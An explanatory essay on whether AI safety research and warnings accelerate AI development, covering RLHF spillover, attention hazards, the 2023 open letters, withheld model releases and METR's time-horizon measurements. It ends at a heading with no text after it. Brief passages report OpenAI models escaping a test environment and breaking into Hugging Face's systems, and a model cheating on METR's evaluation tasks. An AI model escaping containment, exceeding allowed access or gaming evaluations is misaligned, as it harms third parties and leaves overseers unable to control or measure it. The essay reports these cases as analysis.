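# How AI safety work may speed up AI development through attention, money and talent

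## What is claimed, and the terms needed to test it

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including harm from systems that escape human control. Much of it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. By September 2026 the company's leaders were openly talking about AGI's arrival, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

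Critics of the field, and some of its own members, argue that safety work has helped to bring AGI closer. The strong form of the claim is that people worried about AI started the race to build it. *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), a New York Times article reposted by ABS News Service, says that the people most afraid of AI "decided they should be the ones to build it", and that distrust then fed a spiralling competition. The philosopher Émile P. Torres goes further in a 2024 Salon essay, *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, writing that "no group has done more to accelerate the race to build AGI" than the "doomers", people who expect advanced AI to kill everyone unless its builders stop or solve the safety problem first. According to Torres, the doomers wrote the papers and blog posts that popularized AGI, organized conferences where early researchers met, supplied early money and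 in some cases founded the companies. Torres finds it plausible that there would be no race today without them. Few people have stated the position so bluntly, but the essay is a polemic and gets some company facts wrong, such as linking DeepMind to Microsoft rather than Google.

The weaker claim is that safety work adds some acceleration through channels other than its technical content, whoever started the race. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) includes this idea in one of its items, which says that safety efforts could speed up AI either directly through technical work or through talent pipelines, funding and awareness. Schmied adds that safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Schmied still puts the chance that the field has done more good than harm at about 60%, but warns that this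 is not a properly considered view.

The weak form is hard to reject outright, since it would be odd if years of papers, conferences, grants and public warnings about AI had no influence on the AI industry. The strong form requires that the influence was large and that the same things would not have happened soon anyway.

### Who the parties are

Effective altruism is a movement that began around 2009. Its members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of them came to see AI as one of the gravest risks of the century. The rationalist community formed at about the same time around LessWrong, a discussion site that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky created. The two groups share many members.

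A frontier laboratory is a company that trains the most capable AI systems of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These companies are the ones accused, and they increasingly issue warnings themselves. Accelerationists want AI development to go faster and see most of the warnings as a threat to progress.

Other critics treat doom and boosterism as a single genre, since stories in which AI ends the world and stories in which it saves the world both present the product to investors as immensely powerful. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an article that the AI Now Institute reposted, argues that talk of extinction encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. The institute studies the social consequences of AI, and its director, Amba Kak, objects that open letters from industry leaders limit who counts as an expert. Sarah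 Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk pushes aside dangers that already exist, such as the use of AI in weapons (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, ABC News, 2026).

The companies reject the suggestion that their warnings are a sales pitch. Anthropic told the AP that it has called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. The White House fears that the same warnings will lead to restrictions. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, dismisses calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

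### Technical and diffuse side effects

Capabilities progress is growth in what AI systems can do, as distinct from how safely they do it. A capability side effect is any increase in the speed of that progress caused by work meant to improve safety.

Some side effects are technical, as when other people reuse a safety researcher's method to build better products. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's outputs and developers train the model to produce outputs that people would judge highly. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) describes how this happened at OpenAI, where Paul Christiano worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 as a first step towards harder problems in alignment, the task of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. After an early success with human feedback, a larger team applied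 the method to language models, a follow-up paper polished it until it seemed ready for production, and some of the team began putting it into products. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) explain in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* why this kind of spillover is predictable. Users prefer smarter models, so a developer who trains a model on users' preferences may also make it more capable in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika call such gains "capabilities externalities". To detect them, they propose measuring both how much a method improves its safety goal and how it affects general ability, for instance accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. A method that raises the safety score without changing general ability has little or no externality.

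A diffuse effect cannot be measured that way, because it runs through other people's attention, money or careers. *SuperHF* (2023), a paper on a simpler alternative to RLHF, reported no significant change in capabilities on its evaluations. It also discussed how the work might hasten general capabilities, a question that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend to every safety researcher. It said that an easier method could make chatbots more usable and create more hype around them, and so accelerate investment and research. The usability is a technical matter, but the hype is a diffuse effect that no test of the model itself would reveal.

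Hendrycks and Mazeika use "diffuse effects" for the indirect ways research lowers risk, such as by improving safety culture. Other researchers have applied the phrase to harm. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and controlling what goes on inside a model, says one diffuse effect may be that people worry less about deceptive AI, which may encourage developers or countries to race harder.

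Technical and diffuse side effects are sometimes hard to separate. In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, credits RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, and ChatGPT with setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. If Habryka is right, a technical side effect (a better chatbot) led to a diffuse one (investment by rivals). Christiano instead thinks ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models already were.

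### The causal chain

A diffuse effect hastens AI only if three things happen in sequence. First, safety work draws attention, money or recruits to AI, or prompts someone to found a company. Second, this brings more research and computing power into developing AI systems. Third, the extra effort makes a given level of capability arrive earlier than it otherwise would have.

Some writers use the term "attention hazard" for the risk created by pointing others to a potent idea, even when everything said about it is already public. To show that safety work did harm in this way, one must first find people who acted because of it. An investor who read a warning and later bought shares in an AI company may have bought them because of the company's revenue instead.

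Even within the safety field, the causes of growth are hard to separate. Field-building means recruiting, training and funding people to work on AI safety. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization with roots in effective altruism, reports that the number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. 80,000 Hours credits much of that growth to active field-building and some to public interest in AI, which was rising anyway.

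The attention, money or people must then reach capabilities work, but a recruit may spend a whole career on safety, and an investor's money may pay for a customer-service app that does little for AGI. Habryka guesses, with huge uncertainty, that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up AGI about a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research. Companies also need time to turn money into work. Another commenter in the same exchange calculated that $50 billion would pay for about 55,000 people, at $900,000 each for salary and equipment, and doubted that a technology company with 100,000 to 200,000 staff could use that much within a year.

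Finally, the added effort must make AI capabilities arrive earlier. The time shift is how much earlier, in days or months, a given level of capability arrives because of an action. Christiano expects safety research to cause only a small shift, partly because returns diminish when many people work on the same thing at once. By contrast, Conjecture, an AI safety company, argues in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that progress compounds, so a small early speedup can bring dangerous systems forward by much more than the original gain. Published guesses of the time shift from single episodes range from a few days to a few months.

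The total effect depends on these steps multiplied together, so it is small if warnings move many investors but nearly all the money goes to projects with no bearing on AGI. The same work may also slow AI down, for example by winning support for regulation, and any estimate of the net effect has to subtract that.

### Counterfactual effect and replaceability

The counterfactual effect of an action is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Every link in the chain depends on this comparison, although nobody observed what would have happened. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* gives the example of a fundraiser who brings in £1,000 for a charity. Total giving stays at a roughly constant share of national income, so most of that money would probably have gone to other charities eventually.

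AI investment has no such fixed ceiling, but the same question applies. Suppose a warning about AI persuades an investor to put $100 million into a laboratory. If $70 million of it would otherwise have gone to a rival laboratory, the warning brought $30 million into the field. If the investor would have put that $30 million into AI a year later, the warning only brought it forward by a year. Christiano suggests measuring ChatGPT's effect on investment in the same way, by how many dollars moved and how far forward in time.

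Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing soon afterwards. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If this surgeon had chosen another career, another surgeon would probably have taken the post, so the first surgeon's true effect is fewer than 100 lives saved.

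How much replaceability reduces the harm of taking a job is usually unknown, so the idea is easy to abuse. The replacement may be worse at the job, or the employer may find nobody. As 80,000 Hours puts it, "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm". The organization apologized for oversimplifying the idea in its early days, when it used replaceability as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs. The idea also faces a moral objection, because most ethical theories that do not judge acts purely by their results forbid harming a person even if someone else is about to do it.

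Replaceability matters a great deal in the debate over AI because so many safety researchers have appealed to it. Christiano thinks other people would have developed RLHF or something equally good. Conjecture replies that obvious ideas can go unused for years when few people work at the cutting edge. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means having a language model reason step by step. A small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew about it for a few years before it spread and laboratories began training models to do it. Conjecture also argues that if every safety researcher excused a small acceleration on the grounds that others would soon have caused it, these accelerations would add up.

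### Whether acceleration is a cost

How much sooner AI arrives because of safety work is a question of fact. People who agree on the answer may still disagree about whether arriving sooner is worse, and by how much.

People who consider acceleration harmful think safety work has a deadline. According to Conjecture, alignment researchers must finish before somebody deploys the first AGI capable of killing everyone. People inside the laboratories say openly that the work is not finished. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as Axios reported. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote the same week that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

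Christiano shares the concern about alignment but doubts that an earlier date does much harm. He argues that few people were doing anything to reduce the risk in 2018, so losing a week then mattered little. He expects most of the effective safety work to come once researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous. He also warns of an overhang, a gap between what AI can already do and what people realize it can do. Holding a method back widens the gap, and progress may then come in a sudden jump when people notice it. Conjecture answers that closing such a gap itself advances capabilities.

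Hendrycks and Mazeika say greater capability has mixed effects on safety, because a more intelligent model can avoid more failures but can also do more damage if people misuse it. They still advise safety researchers to avoid advancing capabilities, since plenty of other people already do that.

Accelerationists reject the premise that speeding up AI development is harmful. They expect AGI to cure diseases and solve the climate crisis, and some of them say that delay kills people whom an earlier AI would have saved. Governments also want speed so that they don't fall behind rivals. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause," arguing that China would not pause and that nothing else would matter if it pulled ahead in AI.

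## How warnings about AI draw interest to it

Anyone who warns that AI could kill everybody is also claiming that AI will become extraordinarily powerful. A listener can believe the claim about power but dismiss the danger, and an investor who does so will see the warning as a reason to put money into AI.

A warning about AI draws interest to it only under certain conditions. The audience must not already believe that AI will be as powerful as the speaker says, since otherwise they learn nothing new. They must also trust the speaker, which is easier when the speaker seems to lose something by speaking, as when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the danger. Journalists must report the warning, as they tend to do with predictions of catastrophe. Finally, people with money, skills or political power must conclude that they should get AI before someone else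 does, although they could just as well conclude that someone should stop it.

The general problem is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an attention hazard in *Information Hazards*. There are countless ways to do harm, and a warning can show people which of them is worth trying, even if it contains no new idea. Bostrom distinguishes this from an idea hazard, in which the general idea does the harm even without the details. For example, the idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission might be all that a well-prepared developer needs.

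The hazard should therefore be greatest while few people are thinking about an idea. A warning about AGI in 2005 could have introduced an ambitious programmer to the subject. By February 2023, ChatGPT had 100 million users, and people had much less to learn from a warning.

### Two precedents from the history of weapons

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that the physicist Leo Szilard had largely written. It warned that uranium might make a new and extremely powerful kind of bomb and hinted that Germany was interested. Roosevelt set up an advisory committee on uranium, and by 1945 the United States had atomic bombs. Fear of a German bomb had helped to start the American programme, though Germany never came close to building one.

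The parallel with AI is loose. Szilard and Einstein wanted the American government to support uranium research, so they intended the acceleration, while most people who warn about AI want slower development. It is also unclear how much their letter mattered. American work stayed small until 1941, when British scientists reported that a bomb was feasible, and that report might have led to a full programme even without the letter.

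Evidence for an attention hazard is rarely as direct as in the case of al-Qaeda's biological weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qaida's Anthrax Program* reproduces a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, sent to a colleague on April 15, 1999. Al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by constantly worrying in public about how easily people could make them. The two men started a programme the following month. Nobody has produced a similar message in which an AI investor names a warning about AI as the reason for investing.

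Even so, the warnings had a limited effect. The programme's budget was only $2,000 to $4,000. By the late 1990s Osama bin Laden was already calling it a religious duty to acquire weapons of mass destruction, so the warnings may have steered an existing ambition more than they created one. Such weapons are also hard to build. The CTC Sentinel (2026) points out that Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, had scientific expertise and plenty of money but still failed to build a true weapon of mass destruction. A technology company could act on a warning about AI far more easily, because it may already have the computers and engineers, but it probably didn't need the warning to notice AI.

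### Fear as marketing

Critics of the technology industry use the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats the industry's boasts in a gloomier tone. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* credits Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, with coining the term. Belshaw came to it through the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks Meta for promising investors a "mind-control ray", meaning advertising so effective that people cannot resist it. A critic who denounces Meta for controlling minds accepts the company's claim that its advertising works this well.

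The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made the same complaint about AI in *Scientific American* in 2023, urging readers to attend to the harm AI already does instead of "end-of-humanity hype". *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists the benefits that critics think companies get from talk of extinction: it attracts investors, makes their products look sophisticated, and draws attention away from copyright and surveillance. Academics and campaigners with no commercial motive can serve these interests without meaning to.

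Warnings about AI can also attract investment without misleading anyone. A market analyst quoted in *AI hype, promotional culture, and affective capitalism* (Bourne, 2024) says that investors who expect AI to take every job can protect themselves only "by owning the damn robots". *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models investors who hold AI shares partly as insurance. If AI destroys their income from work, the shares should rise and make up some of the loss. In the model, this demand raises AI share prices.

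In the model, the risk of extinction instead reduces the premium on AI shares. The futures in which AI is powerful enough to produce enormous growth are also the ones in which it is most likely to kill everyone, including the shareholders who would have profited. If the model is right, warnings about mass unemployment make AI shares more attractive than warnings about extinction do, and critics are wrong to treat all frightening talk about AI as equally good for business.

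Investors react to claims about how well AI works. *U.S. tech stocks slide after Altman warns of ‘bubble’ in AI* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Nvidia's shares fell 3.5% and Palantir's nearly 10% in August 2025, after an MIT study claimed that 95% of companies were getting no return from AI and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned of a bubble. If disappointing news about AI can lower share prices, impressive news can presumably raise them, but it doesn't follow that frightening news does too.

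### The 2023 letters

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 33,000 people eventually signed it. At the end of May another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 AI scientists and executives signed it, including the heads of several companies building the technology.

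Both documents received a lot of coverage. The day after the pause letter appeared, Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, reported plenty of commentary, much of it critical, and little response from OpenAI, Microsoft or Google. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, studied how excitement over chatbots grew, using New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024, company web pages and public statements by prominent technology figures. According to Bareis, the frenzy peaked when the pause letter was published. Bareis also argues that the apocalyptic language brought chatbots "maximum attention". No company paused, and although Italy banned ChatGPT for about a month, it did so over privacy.

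The excitement peaked when the letter came out, but this timing does not show that the letter caused it. People may have written the letter because chatbots were already widespread, and journalists may have covered it for the same reason. Bareis also acknowledges that the study leaves out investment and share prices, which matter most for the speed of AI development.

Bourne writes that venture capital for AI had been falling when the two letters appeared, and that in the following weeks American technology shares rallied, adding more than $4 trillion to the value of the Nasdaq 100. Bourne concludes that "doomsday hype" once again inflated a market bubble. The evidence for this conclusion is thin. It appears to come from a single magazine article from June 12, 2023, less than two weeks after the second letter, and a rally that follows a letter may have other causes. If the letters had set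 off a rush into AI companies, one would also expect the number of deals to rise, but Bourne reports that AI deal-making fell by 18% in the third quarter of 2023, to its lowest quarterly level since 2017.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They accept that funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the growth, and suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute and so has an interest in the answer, but the order of events supports their explanation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI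 in January 2023, two months before the pause letter.

The letters could still have added to a boom that was already under way. An investor who thought chatbots were toys might have changed their mind after seeing that Hinton had signed a statement about extinction. But by then investors could try the product themselves, and that is a better guide to future sales than its makers' fears.

### Releases that companies withheld

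When a company withholds its own product, the warning is more persuasive than a letter because it costs the company money. It also gives critics better grounds for suspicion, because outsiders cannot use the model to test the company's claims.

OpenAI set the pattern in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing in fairly convincing prose. The company worried that people would use it to deceive others on a large scale, so it first released only a small version, then larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November. In a retrospective on a personal blog, Joseph Crawford says that the mixture of impressive claims, safety language and partial access generated enormous attention, whatever OpenAI intended. In July, halfway through the staged release, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. The investment is consistent with the idea that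 warnings attract money, but the deal also made Microsoft OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, which was reason enough for a company that sells cloud computing to invest.

The reception of OpenAI's next models suggests that restricting access is not an especially good way to create excitement. Bourne quotes a remark from Bender and Hanna's podcast about GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to only a few people in 2020. Most of the hype came from people speculating about a tool they had only heard of, and it soon faded. OpenAI released ChatGPT to everyone and let the public create the hype. ChatGPT succeeded in large part because anybody could use it, and warnings contributed little.

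When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it said that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access only to selected organizations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers obtained similar tools. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, a document on the model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that this was the company's first model card for a model that customers could not buy.

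The coverage reached well beyond the technology press. CCStartup recounts that within days the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary had summoned the heads of the big banks to an emergency meeting about Mythos, and a New York Times columnist was imagining teenagers hacking the power grid. Some enthusiasts took the model as proof that AGI was near. Altman called the launch "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to building a bomb and then selling people a shelter for $100 million, according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, which had itself withheld GPT-2, so his accusation deserves some skepticism. But observers with less at stake had the same suspicion. Trent, in *Anthropic's Mythos*, asked whether the announcement was carefully crafted hype and said that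 claims of a model too dangerous to release are catnip for the technology media.

Others accepted that the danger was real. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought the software industry needed time to prepare. The two views are compatible, since Anthropic may have restricted Mythos for good reasons and also gained a great deal of publicity by doing so.

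The fall in cybersecurity shares after news of the model leaked is weak evidence that the warning mattered. The leak came on March 27, eleven days before the official announcement, and ShareCompare (2026) reported CrowdStrike down 5.4%, Palo Alto Networks 5.5% and Tenable 8.3% that afternoon. Digital Today attributed the fall to concern that tools from AI companies would take business from security firms, which has little to do with fear of catastrophe. An ordinary product launch the month before supports this explanation, because it was followed by larger falls. In February Anthropic launched an experimental tool that scans code for flaws, without any talk of a model too dangerous to sell. *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (B2B News, 2026) reported that CrowdStrike and Zscaler lost nearly 10% in a day and Tenable 12%.

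Some investors drew the opposite lesson from Mythos. Ramaswamy argued in *CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks Are Underappreciated AI Cybersecurity Bets* that this was the time to buy shares in security companies, because such models would increase the need for protection. Either way, a fall in a security company's share price does not send money to an AI laboratory.

Anthropic's own funding is more relevant. In February 2026 the company raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, when its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). About a week after the Mythos announcement, AllMind's *Anthropic draws investor interest at $800B valuation* described offers at more than twice that valuation. At the end of May the company raised another $65 billion at $965 billion. *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion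 valuation* (Nolan, 2026) lists Mythos among the sources of the company's momentum, along with a surge in consumer users and growing business use of its programming tool, Claude Code.

Revenue growth explains most of the rise in Anthropic's valuation. By May its sales were running at $47 billion a year, more than three times the February figure, while its valuation had grown about two and a half times. Investors were therefore paying about 27 times annual revenue in February and about 21 times in May. If fear of Mythos had made Anthropic shares more attractive regardless of revenue, one might have expected that multiple to rise. The comparison is rough, because fast-growing companies usually trade at lower multiples as they get bigger, and the publicity may have won Anthropic some of its new customers. But those customers were paying for other products, since Mythos was still not on general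 sale at the end of May.

### What researchers have measured

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best controlled evidence on how people react to warnings about AI. It reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like New York Times headlines.

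Reading about existential threats made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, their rating rose by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The third study also used a ten-point scale, on which the rating rose by 0.31, but that result was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

These numbers suggest that hearing a warning does make people believe AI is more powerful, which is the first step of the advertising argument, but that the effect is small. In the first study, the existential headlines also slightly raised belief in AI's capacity for immediate harm, by 0.18 points, although this effect did not hold up after correction in the third. However, the capability question mixed power with probability, because it was about how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing"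 each problem. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this and asked about likelihood and impact separately in the later studies. The second study also included questions on how powerful people thought AI was and whether they supported policies to govern it, but the main text of the article gives no results for either.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and they found no consistent effect. In the second study, participants who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after correction. The larger third study found no such drop. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. These results give little support to the claim that talk of extinction crowds out other worries among the general public,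 though lawmakers and funders may behave differently. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as human, makes the same reservation and lists the effect on funding as an open question.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public mobilization, partly because people avoid thinking about death and have trouble grasping exponential growth. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. If they are right, extinction warnings work poorly on the public, whether the aim is to restrain AI or to sell it.

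Nobody has measured how warnings about AI affect investment in it. The closest study, *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), uses 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 to test whether American shares that are more exposed to news about AI risk earn different returns. It tests four kinds of risk jointly (privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and economic harm) and finds that returns differ for at least one. None of the four is the loss of control over AI that most extinction warnings are about. The study also concerns the returns investors get for bearing a risk, which is little evidence of whether a warning brings new money to an AI laboratory.

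A direct test would compare the share prices of AI companies with the rest of the market in the days around each warning. That would be difficult for 2023, because OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares, and the share prices of Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, moved for many reasons other than AI. A survey experiment on professional investors would be easier, but surprisingly, no one seems to have done one.

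### Warnings that slow AI down

The same message can also persuade people to restrain AI. *Hedging the Singularity* gives an economic reason for this too: people who fear losing their livelihood to AI and cannot insure against the loss may rationally prefer to block AI development, even when society as a whole would gain from it. A wealthy investor can respond to the fear by buying shares, but someone who lives on a salary can do little besides vote.

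Some cases weigh against the stories about marketing. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, helped draft a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required safety testing and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. That year the European Commission chose Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who had signed both 2023 documents, to chair work on a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic withheld Mythos, its most capable model, from most customers for at least seven weeks after announcing it, and so gave up sales, whatever publicity it gained.

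In July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies signed a letter to Washington about slowing AI down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that many of the signatories did not want a pause yet, but wanted the companies to have the option later, with support from a third party. The letter came soon after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident probably did more than any earlier warning to create demand for a way to slow AI down. It is similarly hard to isolate the effect of warnings on investment, since ChatGPT accounts for more of it than the letters do. It would be unfair to credit warnings with all new regulation while attributing all new investment to products, or the reverse.

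Some of the reaction is hostile. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reports that a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in April 2026, days after someone fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre. The column asks who stoked the hostility, given that AI executives had spent years describing their work in alarming terms. Opposition to data centres could slow AI by making the centres harder to build. But the note at the councillor's house read "no data centers", and people oppose data centres for many reasons besides a fear of extinction.

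### Governments as an audience

Governments have more power than any investor to speed up or restrain AI, and the 2023 warnings reached them quickly. Bengio testified to the US Senate twice that year. In September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in a speech to the European Parliament. *Big bang, low bar* describes how the same question reached the White House and Downing Street before Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. A particular text's influence is easier to trace on governments than on investors.

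How governments responded to the warnings is less clear. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations, because each hears that AI will be all-powerful and wants to have it first. Swoboda and colleagues reply that many warnings do not present AI that way. For instance, a warning that a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon gives a country no obvious reason to build a bigger chatbot. Bourne counts the Bletchley summit as part of the hype, while its organizers saw it as a step towards making AI safer, and both could be right about different attendees.

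Warnings about military abilities carry a greater risk of feeding a race, because the danger is what makes the technology attractive. A model that can break into any operating system is a threat to a bank, but to an intelligence agency it is also a tool. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped call the bank chiefs together over the risk from Mythos and, in the same month, according to AllMind, hailed the model as a key advantage in the AI race with China.

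By the time Bessent ruled out a pause in September 2026, the administration had accepted what the warnings implied about AI's power but rejected the slowdown that many of the people giving them wanted. This is what an attention hazard would look like in a government. But the US government also had other reasons to believe in AI's power, including the models themselves and the companies that sell them. Its rivalry with China also predates the warnings of 2023. Bourne traces American talk of losing a technological race with China to Donald Trump's first term, which ended almost two years before ChatGPT's release.

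## How safety research and forecasts draw investment

Safety researchers measure what AI systems can do, develop methods that also improve products, and forecast when new abilities will arrive. This work is more useful to investors deciding what to buy than a warning that AI may destroy the world, which gives them little help.

The best-known measurement is a graph by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, as an aid to managing risk. They pointed out that sufficiently capable AI could develop weapons or copy itself outside human control, and that many leading developers had committed to basing their safeguards on what their models could do.

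### What the time-horizon graph measures

Most tests of AI produce a percentage score, which is hard to relate to real work, and new models soon reach the top of the scale. Kwa and colleagues instead measured ability by how long tasks take people. Their 170 tasks were mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a program that simulates share trades so that it runs 30 times faster takes eight hours.

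Skilled people attempted most of the tasks, and METR used the average time of those who succeeded as a task's length. It then tested 13 models from 2019 to 2025 on the same tasks.

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. If t is the length of a task in minutes and p is the model's chance of completing it, the curve is

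log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α is larger for more capable models, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. A hypothetical model with α = 3.6 and β = 0.6 would have a 50% horizon of 2⁶, or 64 minutes. It would have a 77% chance of completing a 16-minute task and a 23% chance of completing one that takes just over four hours. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, would be only about 13 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, whose 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than their 50% horizons.

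Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. The horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that trend continued, AI would reach a horizon of one working month between late 2028 and early 2031.

Growth now looks faster. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and revised its estimates. The doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days, but it was 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Part of the change since 2023 came from the new choice of tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a commentator's page that draws on METR's data as they stood in October 2026, gives 129 days for the period since 2023, along with these horizons for individual models:

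| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% confidence interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

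The last row is at the limit of what the tasks can measure. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June 2026, METR could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on tasks. According to Metavert, the model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

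METR responded with harder tasks. Its November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarizes the results as showing that progress remains exponential on some tasks, but that models are weaker at work that needs judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Even on this task, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline above its bar, while models from a year earlier fell clearly below it.

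### What investors have done with it

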